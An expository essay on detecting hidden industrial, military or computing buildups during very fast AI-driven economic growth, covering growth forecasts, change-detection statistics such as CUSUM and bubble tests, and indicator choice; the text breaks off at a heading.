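# Detecting an abnormal industrial buildup when the whole economy is growing very fast

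## What a monitor looks for, and how fast the economy around it might grow

Monitoring for an industrial or military buildup means watching quantities such as electricity use, construction and equipment purchases for signs that a country or firm is building more than ordinary business would explain. Arms-control inspectors and intelligence analysts have long done this, and researchers who follow artificial intelligence (AI) now do it for computing centres. All of them need to know the ordinary level of what they watch. Some researchers expect advanced AI to make whole economies grow by tens of percent a year, which would keep changing the ordinary level of nearly everything.

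Suppose one region's electricity use rose 40% in a year. If the surrounding economy and its electricity use grew 3%, the region is using about 36% more power than general growth explains, and that excess needs an explanation, such as a new smelter, a cluster of data centres, or perhaps an undeclared weapons plant. If the surrounding economy and its electricity use grew 35%, the excess is only about 4%, which could result from a hot summer or a factory opening a few weeks early.

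The *baseline* is the level and growth that the region's electricity use would show if nothing abnormal were happening. An *outlier buildup* is productive, computing or military capacity that one actor adds, openly or in secret, beyond what ordinary growth explains. The analyst cannot inspect everything and so needs an *anomaly flag*, a rule for where to look, such as "inspect any region whose electricity use grows 20 percentage points faster than the national figure". The flag's *statistical power* is the probability that it raises an alarm when a buildup of a stated size exists, and its *false alarm rate* is how often it raises one when nothing abnormal is happening. The *detection delay* is the time between the start of a buildup and the alarm.

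If one of 200 regions hides a buildup, and a flag has a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% a year, the analyst should expect the year's list to contain about ten ordinary regions, with an 80% chance that it also includes the one with the buildup. Raising the threshold from 20 points to 30 would spare the inspectors some wasted visits, but it would also lower the power and delay detection of a buildup that grows gradually. Fast growth worsens this tradeoff to the extent that it makes the baseline harder to predict. If the baseline rose by exactly 35% every year, the analyst could simply subtract it.

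Delay also matters more when everything grows quickly. The people who would have to respond, for example by negotiating access or building up their own capacity, need months or years to do it. During a six-month delay, capacity that grows 3% a year gains about 1.5%, while capacity that doubles every year gains 41%. In an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production, as Binder observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, researchers at the research group Forethought, discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. They suggest that an economy twice the size of a rival's could bring 30 years of technological advantage. That figure is speculative, but people who take it seriously have reason to want early warning. The methods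 for providing it still need work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes better ways to prevent, deter or detect covert projects in its list of further work on *Plan A*, its scenario of an international slowdown of AI.

An analyst can use several kinds of measure. A *fixed threshold* is a limit in absolute units, such as a rule that every data centre drawing more than 100 megawatts must register. A *ratio indicator* divides one of an actor's quantities by another, such as a country's military spending by its GDP. A *relative share* is one actor's portion of the total across all actors, such as a country's share of the world's AI chips. General growth pushes ordinary sites over a fixed threshold, but ratios and shares can stay the same.

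### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth* here means output growing for years at tens of percent a year or more. The argument for it starts from the fact that a firm can order more machines but cannot manufacture workers, so beyond some point extra factories stand idle for lack of staff. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could produce the workforce too, and output could go back into building more capacity.

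Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketch how this might unfold in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct it, watching through phones or cameras and advising each worker in real time. They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, once, by multiplying a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs. They base the first factor on the best workers within a firm, who currently produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the second on top firms, which are about three times as productive as the mean. Multiplying these two factors assumes the gains are separate, but top firms presumably owe part of their lead to better workers.

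In the second stage, robots replace human physical labor and build more robots and factories. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time under full automation in two ways. The first compares US manufacturing's annual output with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio is roughly one to two, which suggests a doubling time of about two years before any gain from better management by AI. The second is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but new factories cost more than rented ones and building quickly adds to the cost, so the estimate rises to between one and two years. It then falls to about a year once AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of the robot's price. The main text gives a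 doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix gives "a few years". Davidson and Hadshar think a third stage, in which very small machines assemble things at the atomic scale, could bring doubling times of days or weeks. That estimate rests on analogies with fruit flies and rats, and a monitor can leave it aside for now.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses better data in an article for AI Frontiers. He works from input-output tables, the US government's accounts of what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The list of what each industry produces in a year is *x*. Part of this output goes into making other goods (*Ax*), part replaces worn-out equipment (*Dx*), and the rest can become new equipment. If every industry grows at the rate *g*, the new equipment comes to *gBx*, where *B* records how much equipment is used per dollar of yearly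 output. If households consume nothing, *x = Ax + Dx + gBx*, and the *g* that solves this with no industry's output below zero is the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow. In an economy with a single good, if a dollar of equipment yields 60 cents a year after materials and wear, *g* is 60%.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the obstacles one at a time. The table converts the series' continuously compounded rates into growth over a full year.

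| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth per year, plants running present hours | Growth per year, plants staffed round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computing cost money | 75% | 120% |
| Ores get poorer, fossil fuels give way | 67% | 101% |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 57% | 80% |
| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

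The analyst's 35% economy is therefore near the bottom of Binder's range, where households still consume a large share of what the machines make. The estimated doubling time is fairly insensitive to errors in the most speculative inputs. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, it lengthens from 1.2 years to 2.1 at present operating hours. These estimates assume that technology stays at its present level, apart from the automation itself. When Binder lets production methods change, in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his central estimate of the maximum growth rate rises to a doubling every four to eight months.

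Binder's figures and Forethought's agree more closely than independent estimates would, because both start from how much US industry produces per dollar of equipment and both assume full automation. Neither is therefore evidence that full automation will happen. Binder writes that current systems are not close to it and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

The make-up of a growing economy may matter to a monitor as much as its growth rate. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. A country preparing for war also shifts towards these industries, so the industrial statistics of an economy that grew this way for peaceful reasons would look rather like those of one that was arming.

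It would not get there at once, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, as the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double even if suitable AI arrived today. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, growing 19% a year and then 41%. So the region that used 40% more power would stand out clearly during the first four years of an industrial explosion and hardly at all after that. The right baseline is the expected growth of whatever the monitor measures, which can be much slower than the growth of output.

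### Reasons to expect slower growth

Most economists do not expect very fast growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, somewhat above the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. The average economist still gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents explained their growth forecasts by citing slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, infrastructure bottlenecks and the way earlier general-purpose technologies had worked through the economy.

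Karger and colleagues also asked economists about a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI systems are better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their median forecast for growth if it happened was 3.5% a year, which would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% a year would. At the lowest growth rate in Binder's table, an economy would grow by about 25% in a single year.

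Binder complains that economists deny the premise. This is partly fair to say of the best-known sceptical estimate, by Daron Acemoglu, which is based on what AI could realistically do in the near term. Karger and colleagues summarise that estimate as adding about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The complaint applies less to the survey, in which economists accepted very capable AI for the sake of argument and still forecast 3.5%. But the scenario described what AI could do, and the survey reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or trouble integrating new systems might limit its use. So the two sides disagree mainly about what happens between the invention of a machine that can do a job and its widespread use. Karger and colleagues likewise find that disagreement about the economic effects of highly capable AI explains more of the spread in long-run forecasts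 than disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

Binder answers that slow adoption only postpones the explosion. If people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is arithmetic, and a fair reply to the claim that a few tasks that are hard to automate would stop the explosion. Binder also argues that a country that banned the robots would fall behind its neighbours as they got rich, but this is a guess about politics, which no input-output table can support. Not all advocates of explosive growth treat it as settled. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose review of the arguments Karger and colleagues cite, give explosive growth about even odds by 2100, on the condition that AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

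Physical production also limits growth in the early years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough for nearly unlimited demand. Output could not rise much above its existing trend until new factories opened. Building a factory takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, although a car plant can be converted in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. Their present supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly thirty times the 16,000 or so built in 2025.

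Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, if demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume ordinary human managers and mostly set aside the feedback loop of robots building robots, which Davidson, Hadshar and Binder rely on. Denain and Rivière's estimates therefore apply to the first few years and are of little use for estimating the ceiling. Those years are useful to a monitor because the factories would be large, with ten million humanoids a year requiring about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

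### What is growing now

No whole economy is growing at the rates in Binder's table. World electricity demand rose 3% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours that year, 17% more than in 2024, according to the agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That implies about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI rose 50%. A cluster of these centres that used 40% more power in 2025 was therefore growing more slowly than AI data centres as a whole, but an analyst who compared it with the national grid would have flagged it as abnormal.

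The agency expects data centres' electricity use to grow more slowly than in recent years, by about 14% a year, reaching 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. It considers the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely because grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips are in short supply. In 2030, data centres would use around 3% of the world's electricity, so even a doubling of the sector would add only about 3% to the total. The agency also expects any general boost to economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035.

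Spending is growing faster than electricity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year, which International Business Times, in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, puts at roughly three times what they spent two years earlier. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS) includes Oracle and finds that the firms spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, up 118% from $105.8 billion a year before. The counts differ in the firms they cover and probably also in how they treat leases, so the baseline depends on which count is used, even for listed companies that publish quarterly accounts.

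Spending is also an imperfect guide to physical capacity. Meta attributed one increase in its forecast this year to more expensive components, so part of the growth is higher prices for the same equipment. In the first nine months of 2026, the same five firms' capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, while their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis reported by Financial Express in *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. The ratio of spending to operating cash flow, a ratio indicator, thus rose from about two-thirds to slightly more than one within a year, even though none of the firms was hiding anything.

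Forecasts for next year are mixed. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. An analyst who used the 84% as next year's baseline could miss a real buildup if the boom slowed, because a 50% rise in one spender's spending would look unremarkable even if everyone else was cutting back.

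## How growth weakens a statistical test for change

Growth that an analyst can predict does not hide a buildup, because she can subtract it. Suppose a region's electricity use starts at *X*, ordinary growth is *g* a year, and a buildup adds a fraction *b* on top. After *t* years the region uses *X*(1 + *g*)ᵗ(1 + *b*), and the logarithm of this is

log *X* + *t* log(1 + *g*) + log(1 + *b*)

Growth affects only the middle term. Once the analyst subtracts that term, a 10% buildup leaves log 1.1, or about 0.095, whether the economy grows 3% or 35% a year. The analyst can use growth rates equally well instead of logarithms. With the buildup, the region would grow 13.3% over one year instead of 3%, or 48.5% instead of 35%, and in both cases it would end 10% above its baseline.

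This works only if the buildup stays the same size relative to the total and the analyst can predict the total as accurately as before. Fast growth can prevent both.

### Five ways to lose power

Measurement error often grows with the total. Suppose a country uses an average of 100 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, including 3 GW at undeclared facilities. An analyst subtracts all the uses she can identify from the electricity the country generates. If the country hides nothing, the remainder averages zero, but errors in the data give it a standard deviation of 2% of the total, or 2 GW. The hidden load is therefore 1.5 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a false alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.3 GW. The test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting the hidden load, is Φ(1.5 − 1.645), or about 44%, where Φ(*z*)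 is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

After five years of 30% growth, the total is 371 GW and the error 7.4 GW. The same 3 GW is now a signal of 0.40 standard deviations, and the power is about 11%, not much better than the 5% from raising alarms at random. After five years of 3% growth, the signal would be 1.29 standard deviations and the power about 36%.

How much this matters depends on whether the danger she is looking for has a fixed size, such as a plant that makes enough material for one bomb, or a relative one, such as an army that must grow with its neighbours' to be able to defeat them. A hidden load that kept pace with the economy would reach 11 GW after five years, and its signal would still be 1.5 standard deviations. The constant 2% error is also an assumption. If the error came from many meters with independent errors, it would grow with the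 square root of their number, to 3.9 GW, and the test's power would fall only to 19%. An error common to all the meters would grow in proportion to the total. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large plants.

Uncertainty about the growth rate is more damaging because it also affects relative buildups. Suppose a military sector worth 3% of output appears on top of ordinary production, and an analyst compares total output with a forecast. If the forecast's typical error is one percentage point, the sector's output equals three standard deviations of forecast error, and the 5% test has a 91% chance of detecting it. If the typical error is ten points, the sector's output equals 0.3 standard deviations, and the chance falls to 9%.

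Fast growth is not necessarily uncertain, but Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy range from 26% to 134% a year, and forecasters would have no earlier example to learn from. Official statistics have also been badly wrong in economies that grew or swung sharply. Errors accumulate if the analyst has to project forward from an old census. Overestimating growth by one percentage point a year produces an error of about three points after three years, which leaves the test with only 26% power to detect the 3% sector.

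Old data can also lose their relevance. If robots replace workers, factories may use much more electricity per dollar of output, and figures from before that change no longer predict what is normal. Statisticians call a lasting change of this kind a structural break. After one, the analyst has to estimate the baseline from a short history. If she fits a straight line to the logarithms of *n* past years and extends it by a year, her forecast has a standard deviation of

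σ√(1 + (4*n* + 2)/(*n*(*n* − 1)))

where σ is the ordinary scatter around the line. This is 1.10σ with twenty years of data and 1.45σ with five. She also has to estimate σ from the same few points, which forces her to set a higher threshold for the same false alarm rate. Against a buildup of 3σ, the power is 91% if she knows the baseline exactly, about 83% with twenty years of data and 48% with five.

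Monthly figures would help, but factory quality control, where these tests originated, needs a long baseline record. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) examines a chart that monitors variability and recommends at least 100 baseline samples, because very early false alarms are more likely with fewer. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which monitors the ratio of two variables, also recommends 100 if the false alarm rate has to meet a firm guarantee. A hundred months is more than eight years, during which an economy growing 30% a year becomes about nine times as large. The average false alarm rate can hide the problem, because early false alarms can become more likely even when the average time between false alarms increases, according to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs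 Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026). An analyst has only one baseline record, which may be unrepresentative.

Publication lags also matter more when the economy grows quickly. If it grows 30% a year and an analyst divides a site's current electricity use by a six-month-old national total, she will overstate the site's share by 14%. She could correct for this if she knew how much the economy had grown since the last figures, but uncertainty about that growth reduces the test's power. If the yearly rate is uncertain by ten points, a six-month lag adds an error of about five points. The lag also adds directly to the detection delay.

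A growing economy also has more sites to check. Suppose 1,000 sites are large enough to matter, one of them hides a buildup, and the test has a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% a year. The analyst should expect ten false alarms and 0.8 true ones a year, so about one alarm in 13 is real. If the number of sites grows 30% a year for five years, to about 3,700, and still only one hides a buildup, the expected number of false alarms rises to 37, and about one alarm in 47 is real. To keep the false alarms at ten, the analyst would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.27%, which lowers the power from 80% to 65%.

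That is a fairly mild loss, and a country with 3.7 times the output could perhaps pay for 3.7 times as many inspectors. The estimate also assumes that growth produces more sites instead of larger ones. If the number of hidden buildups grew as fast as the number of sites, the proportion of true alarms would stay the same.

### Adding up the evidence month by month

The calculations so far use a single observation. But a hidden load that runs for months affects every month's figures, and an analyst can add up the evidence with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain the test in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of methods for detecting changes as data arrive.

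The analyst first specifies how the monthly figure would vary with and without a buildup. Each month she calculates the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the new figure is with a buildup than without one. She adds it to a running total. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero, so that years of ordinary figures cannot offset later evidence of a buildup. She raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

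If errors are normal and the suspected shift is *s* standard deviations, a figure *x* standard deviations above the baseline adds *sx* − *s*²/2 to the CUSUM total. In the 100 GW country, *s* is 1.5. Suppose the unexplained remainder is 3.0, 2.6, 3.2, 2.9 and 3.2 GW in five successive months. These figures add 1.13, 0.83, 1.28, 1.05 and 1.28, for a total of 5.55. A CUSUM test with a threshold of 4.79 therefore raises an alarm in the fifth month, although no month exceeds the 3.3 GW needed to trigger the single-observation test.

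Xie and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between false alarms and delay with simulated data whose mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. In that run, a threshold of 2 detects the change after 60 more observations. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

A simple approximation relates the two. After a change, the total rises by an average of *s*²/2 per observation. Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each observation provides for telling the two conditions apart. If γ is the average time between false alarms, a threshold of log γ is high enough, and dividing it by the information per observation gives

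delay ≈ log γ / (*s*²/2)

Lorden (1971) showed in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* that rules of this kind come close to the best possible performance when false alarms are very rare. He judged a rule by its average delay under the worst possible starting date and earlier data. Moustakides (1986) then proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that Page's rule is exactly optimal by the same measure. Under these assumptions, the analyst can therefore shorten the delay only by tolerating more false alarms or getting more informative data.

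Suppose an analyst accepts one false alarm in ten years of monthly data, so γ is 120 and its logarithm is 4.79. If the signal is 1.5 standard deviations, each month provides 1.125 units of information, and the approximation gives a delay of about four months. If the signal is 0.40 standard deviations, each month provides 0.08 units, and the delay is about 59 months. Because information depends on the square of the signal, a signal 3.7 times weaker takes nearly 14 times as long to detect.

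The approximation overstates the delay for weak signals. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, review exact formulas for data that arrive continuously. With a threshold *h*, the average time between false alarms is (2/*s*²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1) and the average delay is (2/*s*²)(e^−*h* + *h* − 1). For the 0.40 signal, a threshold of 4.79 would cause less than one false alarm a century, which is much stricter than the analyst wants. Lowering the threshold to 2.6 gives one false alarm in ten years and cuts the delay to about 20 months. The table compares the approximation, these formulas, and a rule that raises an alarm on any single month's figure, all at the same false alarm rate.

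| Country's total use | Signal of 3 GW, in standard deviations | Delay with single-month alarm | Delay with CUSUM, approximation | Delay with CUSUM, exact formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW, at the start | 1.50 | 5.4 months | 4.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 116 GW, after five years at 3% | 1.29 | 7.4 months | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 371 GW, after five years at 30% | 0.40 | 43 months | 59 months | 20 months |

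Even 20 months is too optimistic, because the formulas assume that the signal stays constant. If the economy keeps growing 30% a year, the error keeps growing too, and each month supplies about 4% less information than the month before. If the 3 GW load starts when the total is already 371 GW, the information from all later months adds up to about 1.9, below the threshold of 2.6. A lucky run of errors could still trigger the alarm, but on average the evidence would never be enough. In the original 100 GW country, the same load would supply enough information within five months, before growth made much difference. In a fast-growing economy, an analyst who misses a buildup of fixed size early may therefore never find it in the national total.

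The formulas also assume that the analyst knows both distributions, that the change is sudden, and that each month's error is unrelated to the next month's. The last assumption is doubtful for economic data. If each month's error carries over 80% of the previous month's, a month supplies only a ninth as much information and the delay is about nine times as long. A meter that always reads 2% too high produces the same error every month, so a longer record doesn't average it out.

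The analyst may also not know the size of the ordinary errors. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) considers normally distributed data whose variance is unknown and could take any value. For a shift of *s* standard deviations, the information per observation then falls from *s*²/2 to ½ log(1 + *s*²). At 1.5 standard deviations this nearly doubles the approximate delay, from 4.3 to 8.1 months, because she cannot be sure whether a large figure reflects a buildup or just noisy data. At 0.40 it makes little difference. A long run of ordinary data can remove most of the added delay by revealing the true variance, but she would not have one after a recent structural break.

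### Ordinary firms with extraordinary growth

Extreme growth rates are more common among firms than a normal distribution would predict. In *Scaling behavior in economics*, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues extended 1996 work by Stanley and colleagues, using data on publicly traded US manufacturers from 1974 to 1993. They measured growth as the logarithm of the ratio of a firm's sales in one year to its sales the year before, and compared firms of similar size. When probability is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the distribution of these growth rates looks like a tent, with a sharp peak and straight sides. The probability that a firm's growth rate exceeds the average by more than *k* standard deviations is then about ½e^(−√2*k*).

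The choice of distribution matters a great deal at the strict thresholds an analyst needs when screening thousands of firms. It hardly matters at a 5% false alarm rate, because the threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations under either distribution. Among 10,000 ordinary firms, a normal distribution predicts 0.3 firms more than four standard deviations above the average, while the tent-shaped one predicts 17. Beyond five standard deviations, the predictions are 0.003 and 4. Amaral and colleagues found that the real tails are somewhat fatter still. A firm may grow this fast because it bought a competitor or won one large contract, but an analyst who assumed a normal distribution would treat the growth as near-proof of something abnormal.

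Adding candidate sites also raises the detection threshold more when errors have heavy tails. In the example above, the analyst had to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.27% as the number of sites grew. With normal errors, that raises the threshold from 2.3 to 2.8 standard deviations. With tent-shaped errors, the threshold rises from 2.8 to 3.7, so a buildup has to be 0.9 standard deviations larger to stand out, rather than 0.5.

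Amaral and colleagues also found that growth rates vary less among large firms than among small ones. The standard deviation of growth falls roughly as size to the power −0.2, so a firm a thousand times larger has about a quarter of the spread. If large firms consisted of many independent divisions, the exponent would be −0.5 and the spread would shrink much faster with size. Because small firms vary more, a single threshold for all firms would flag mostly small ones. A threshold that depends on size would be more sensitive to unusual growth in large firms, which have more capacity to build something dangerous. Later work, such as *A Model for Scaling in Firms' Size and Growth Rate Distribution* (2013), treats the tent shape and the effect of size as general regularities. Whether they would hold during explosive growth is an open question, since Amaral and colleagues' data come from two decades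 of ordinary growth.

### Tests for explosive series

Another approach is to look for growth that accelerates. Economists use it to detect speculative bubbles, most often with the tests of Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. In outline, an analyst regresses each change in a series on the level before it:

*yₜ* − *yₜ₋₁* = α + β*yₜ₋₁* + error

Under the null hypothesis, β is zero and the series is a random walk, in which each value equals the last plus a random step and perhaps a steady drift. If β is positive, the series is explosive, meaning that its increases get larger as its level rises. The analyst looks for an explosive episode within a longer calm period by repeating the regression over many stretches of the data and taking the strongest result.

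An economy that grows 35% a year fails this test even without a bubble or buildup, because each year's increase is 35% of the previous level and β is 0.35. Taking logarithms solves the problem if growth is steady, since the series becomes a random walk with drift, but not if growth speeds up. In the industrial explosion that Binder describes, growth in electricity generation would speed up, so even the logarithm of generation would curve upwards. Rejecting the null hypothesis would then be correct, but it would not show whether anyone was building more than the baseline.

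*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates share prices in a market with no speculation, where a new technology temporarily raises dividend growth. Investors anticipate the higher dividends, so prices accelerate while firms are still adopting the technology. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them in 93% of simulations when applied to prices with the trend removed, and in every simulation when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

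The remedy is to estimate how much of the price technology explains, using productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and to test only what remains. In the simulations, removing the true technology component restored the 5% rate. For the Nasdaq index, the original test flagged May 1996 and November 1999 to March 2000. The adjusted test flagged only December 1999 to March 2000, just before the dot-com crash. It found nothing explosive in the AI share rally of 2020 to 2025 as a whole, although it still flagged Tesla and Apple individually.

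Chen and colleagues do not conclude from this that the rally contains no bubble. High share prices can encourage investment and patenting, so the adjustment may remove part of a bubble along with the effect of technology. Industrial monitoring would have the same problem. If an analyst explains a region's growth by its orders for steel and transformers, a buildup that raises those orders will look like ordinary growth. A signal that remains after the adjustment is therefore stronger evidence for a buildup than the lack of a signal is against one. The relation between prices and technology also changed over time in both episodes, so the adjustment itself depends on a changing baseline.

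*Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019) uses a simpler check, applying the test both to the price of European carbon permits and to the factors that should drive it. An explosive price counts as evidence of a bubble only if its drivers are not explosive. An analyst studying a region's electricity use could test industrial output and population growth in the same way. This would prevent many false alarms, but during an industrial explosion nearly every driver would be explosive, so the comparison would have little power.

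### Baselines that drift

Recent work on change detection no longer assumes a fixed baseline. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls a single distribution for ordinary conditions "extremely oversimplified" and allows any distribution whose mean stays below a limit. A drifting sensor then causes no false alarms as long as it stays within the limit, but this allowance makes the test less sensitive. If the unexplained remainder in the 100 GW country could drift up to 1 GW for ordinary reasons, only 2 GW of the hidden load would count as evidence. The signal would fall from 1.5 standard deviations to 1, and the approximate delay would rise from 4.3 months to 9.6.

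A baseline that wanders without limit makes detection even harder. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) models a baseline that takes a random step in every period and occasionally jumps. When it jumps, the analyst cannot tell from the data how much of the movement was the jump and how much was an ordinary step. Because the baseline continues from its new level, extra months of the same load add almost no information. She therefore has one chance to notice a sudden buildup, when it first appears, though a buildup that continues to expand gives her more.

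The analyst could instead keep re-estimating the baseline from recent data. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) compares the two approaches on simulated data with correlated errors. Fixing the baseline after a short training period did much worse than re-estimating it as data arrived. The fixed baseline did better when its training period covered all the data before the change, but an analyst in a fast-changing economy rarely has a stable record that long.

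Re-estimation also has a drawback, because a slow buildup can become part of the baseline. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) describes a test that adds older observations to the baseline if they have not triggered an alarm. This gives the test more data, but if it does not detect a weak change quickly, data from after the change enter the baseline and the test can lose power. Suppose a hidden programme raises a region's growth from 35% to 38% a year. An analyst who uses last year's growth as this year's baseline would see an excess of three percentage points in the first year and none in the second.

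*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) tries to avoid this by storing several patterns of normal behaviour and switching them on and off, so an anomaly that comes and goes does not gradually become normal. On six real datasets, the method did as well as or better than eight others. It can also add new normal patterns when unfamiliar behaviour becomes frequent, so a factory that opened and never closed would presumably come to count as normal. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) instead tests for changes large enough to matter in a series whose mean varies anyway. This suits a monitor who can say in advance how large a buildup would be dangerous. She could then keep an old reference level instead of treating each small step as normal.

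### What better data can recover

Better models help by explaining part of the error. If temperature records and a list of factory openings accounted for three-quarters of the variance in the 371 GW country, they would halve the standard deviation and double the signal, from 0.40 to 0.81. Power would rise from 11% to 20%. Restoring the original 44% would require explaining 93% of the variance, which would cut the error from 2% of the total to 0.54%.

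More frequent data help only if they add information. Weekly figures with the same independent 2% error would reduce the CUSUM delay for the weak signal from about 20 months to eight. But if weekly figures are about twice as noisy as monthly ones, as they would be if the monthly figure were their average, a month of them contains no more information than one monthly figure, and the gain nearly disappears. Prompt publication helps more reliably because it removes the publication lag regardless of the errors.

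An analyst can also pool different kinds of evidence, such as cooling-water use, transformer imports and rail deliveries. If their errors are independent, about 14 series with a signal of 0.40 each would together provide the original 1.5. But the errors in economic series usually have common causes. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, even an unlimited number of series cannot raise the combined signal above 0.90 standard deviations, which gives a power of 23%.

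Pooling many regions removes the need to forecast the national growth rate, because the regions' average growth shows how fast the whole economy is moving and the analyst can compare each region with the others. Monitoring more series lengthens the detection delay mainly when each signal is weak. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) examines a rule that runs a separate CUSUM test on each of *N* series and raises an alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. When false alarms are rare, the delay exceeds the best possible by at most (2/*s*²) log *N*, where *s* is the size of the signal in standard deviations. Going from 1,000 series to 3,700 raises that limit by only 1.2 months for signals of 1.5 standard deviations, but by 16 months for signals of 0.40.

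Dividing the total into smaller areas helps most when the load has a fixed size. If the 371 GW country were divided into 37 regions of 10 GW, each still with an error of 2%, a 3 GW load would equal 15 standard deviations of its region's error. Smaller areas are probably less predictable, but if regional errors depended on size as firms' growth rates do, each region's error would be about 4%, and the load would still equal seven standard deviations.

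The analyst would then have to identify each new load. At 30% growth, the 371 GW country adds about 111 GW in a year, equivalent to 37 ordinary loads of 3 GW, or one in every region. The 116 GW country, growing at 3%, adds about 3.5 GW, barely more than one such load nationwide. Her remainder stays small only if she can identify new loads about as fast as they start up. In the fast-growing country, a few months' delay in registering new factories could leave tens of gigawatts unexplained.

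## How fixed thresholds, ratios and shares behave when everything grows

An analyst who cannot forecast growth accurately can choose an indicator that depends less on growth. Growth common to everyone cancels out of a ratio or a share, but not out of a quantity compared with a fixed threshold.

The table applies all three to a small country in a world that grows 30% a year. Each number is the value after five years divided by the starting value.

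| What the country does | Military production | Military production over GDP | Share of world military production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows like everyone else | 3.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Hides a force and never enlarges it (hidden part only) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Doubles the part of its output that goes to the military | 7.4 | 2 | about 2 |
| Grows 80% a year, military included | 18.9 | 1 | about 5 |

In the first row, military production nearly quadruples and may cross a fixed threshold even though nothing abnormal happens. The ratio does not change when a country outgrows everyone else while spending the usual fraction of its output on its military. None of the indicators rises for a hidden force of constant size, so a fixed threshold will detect such a force only if the force exceeds the threshold from the start.

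### Fixed thresholds

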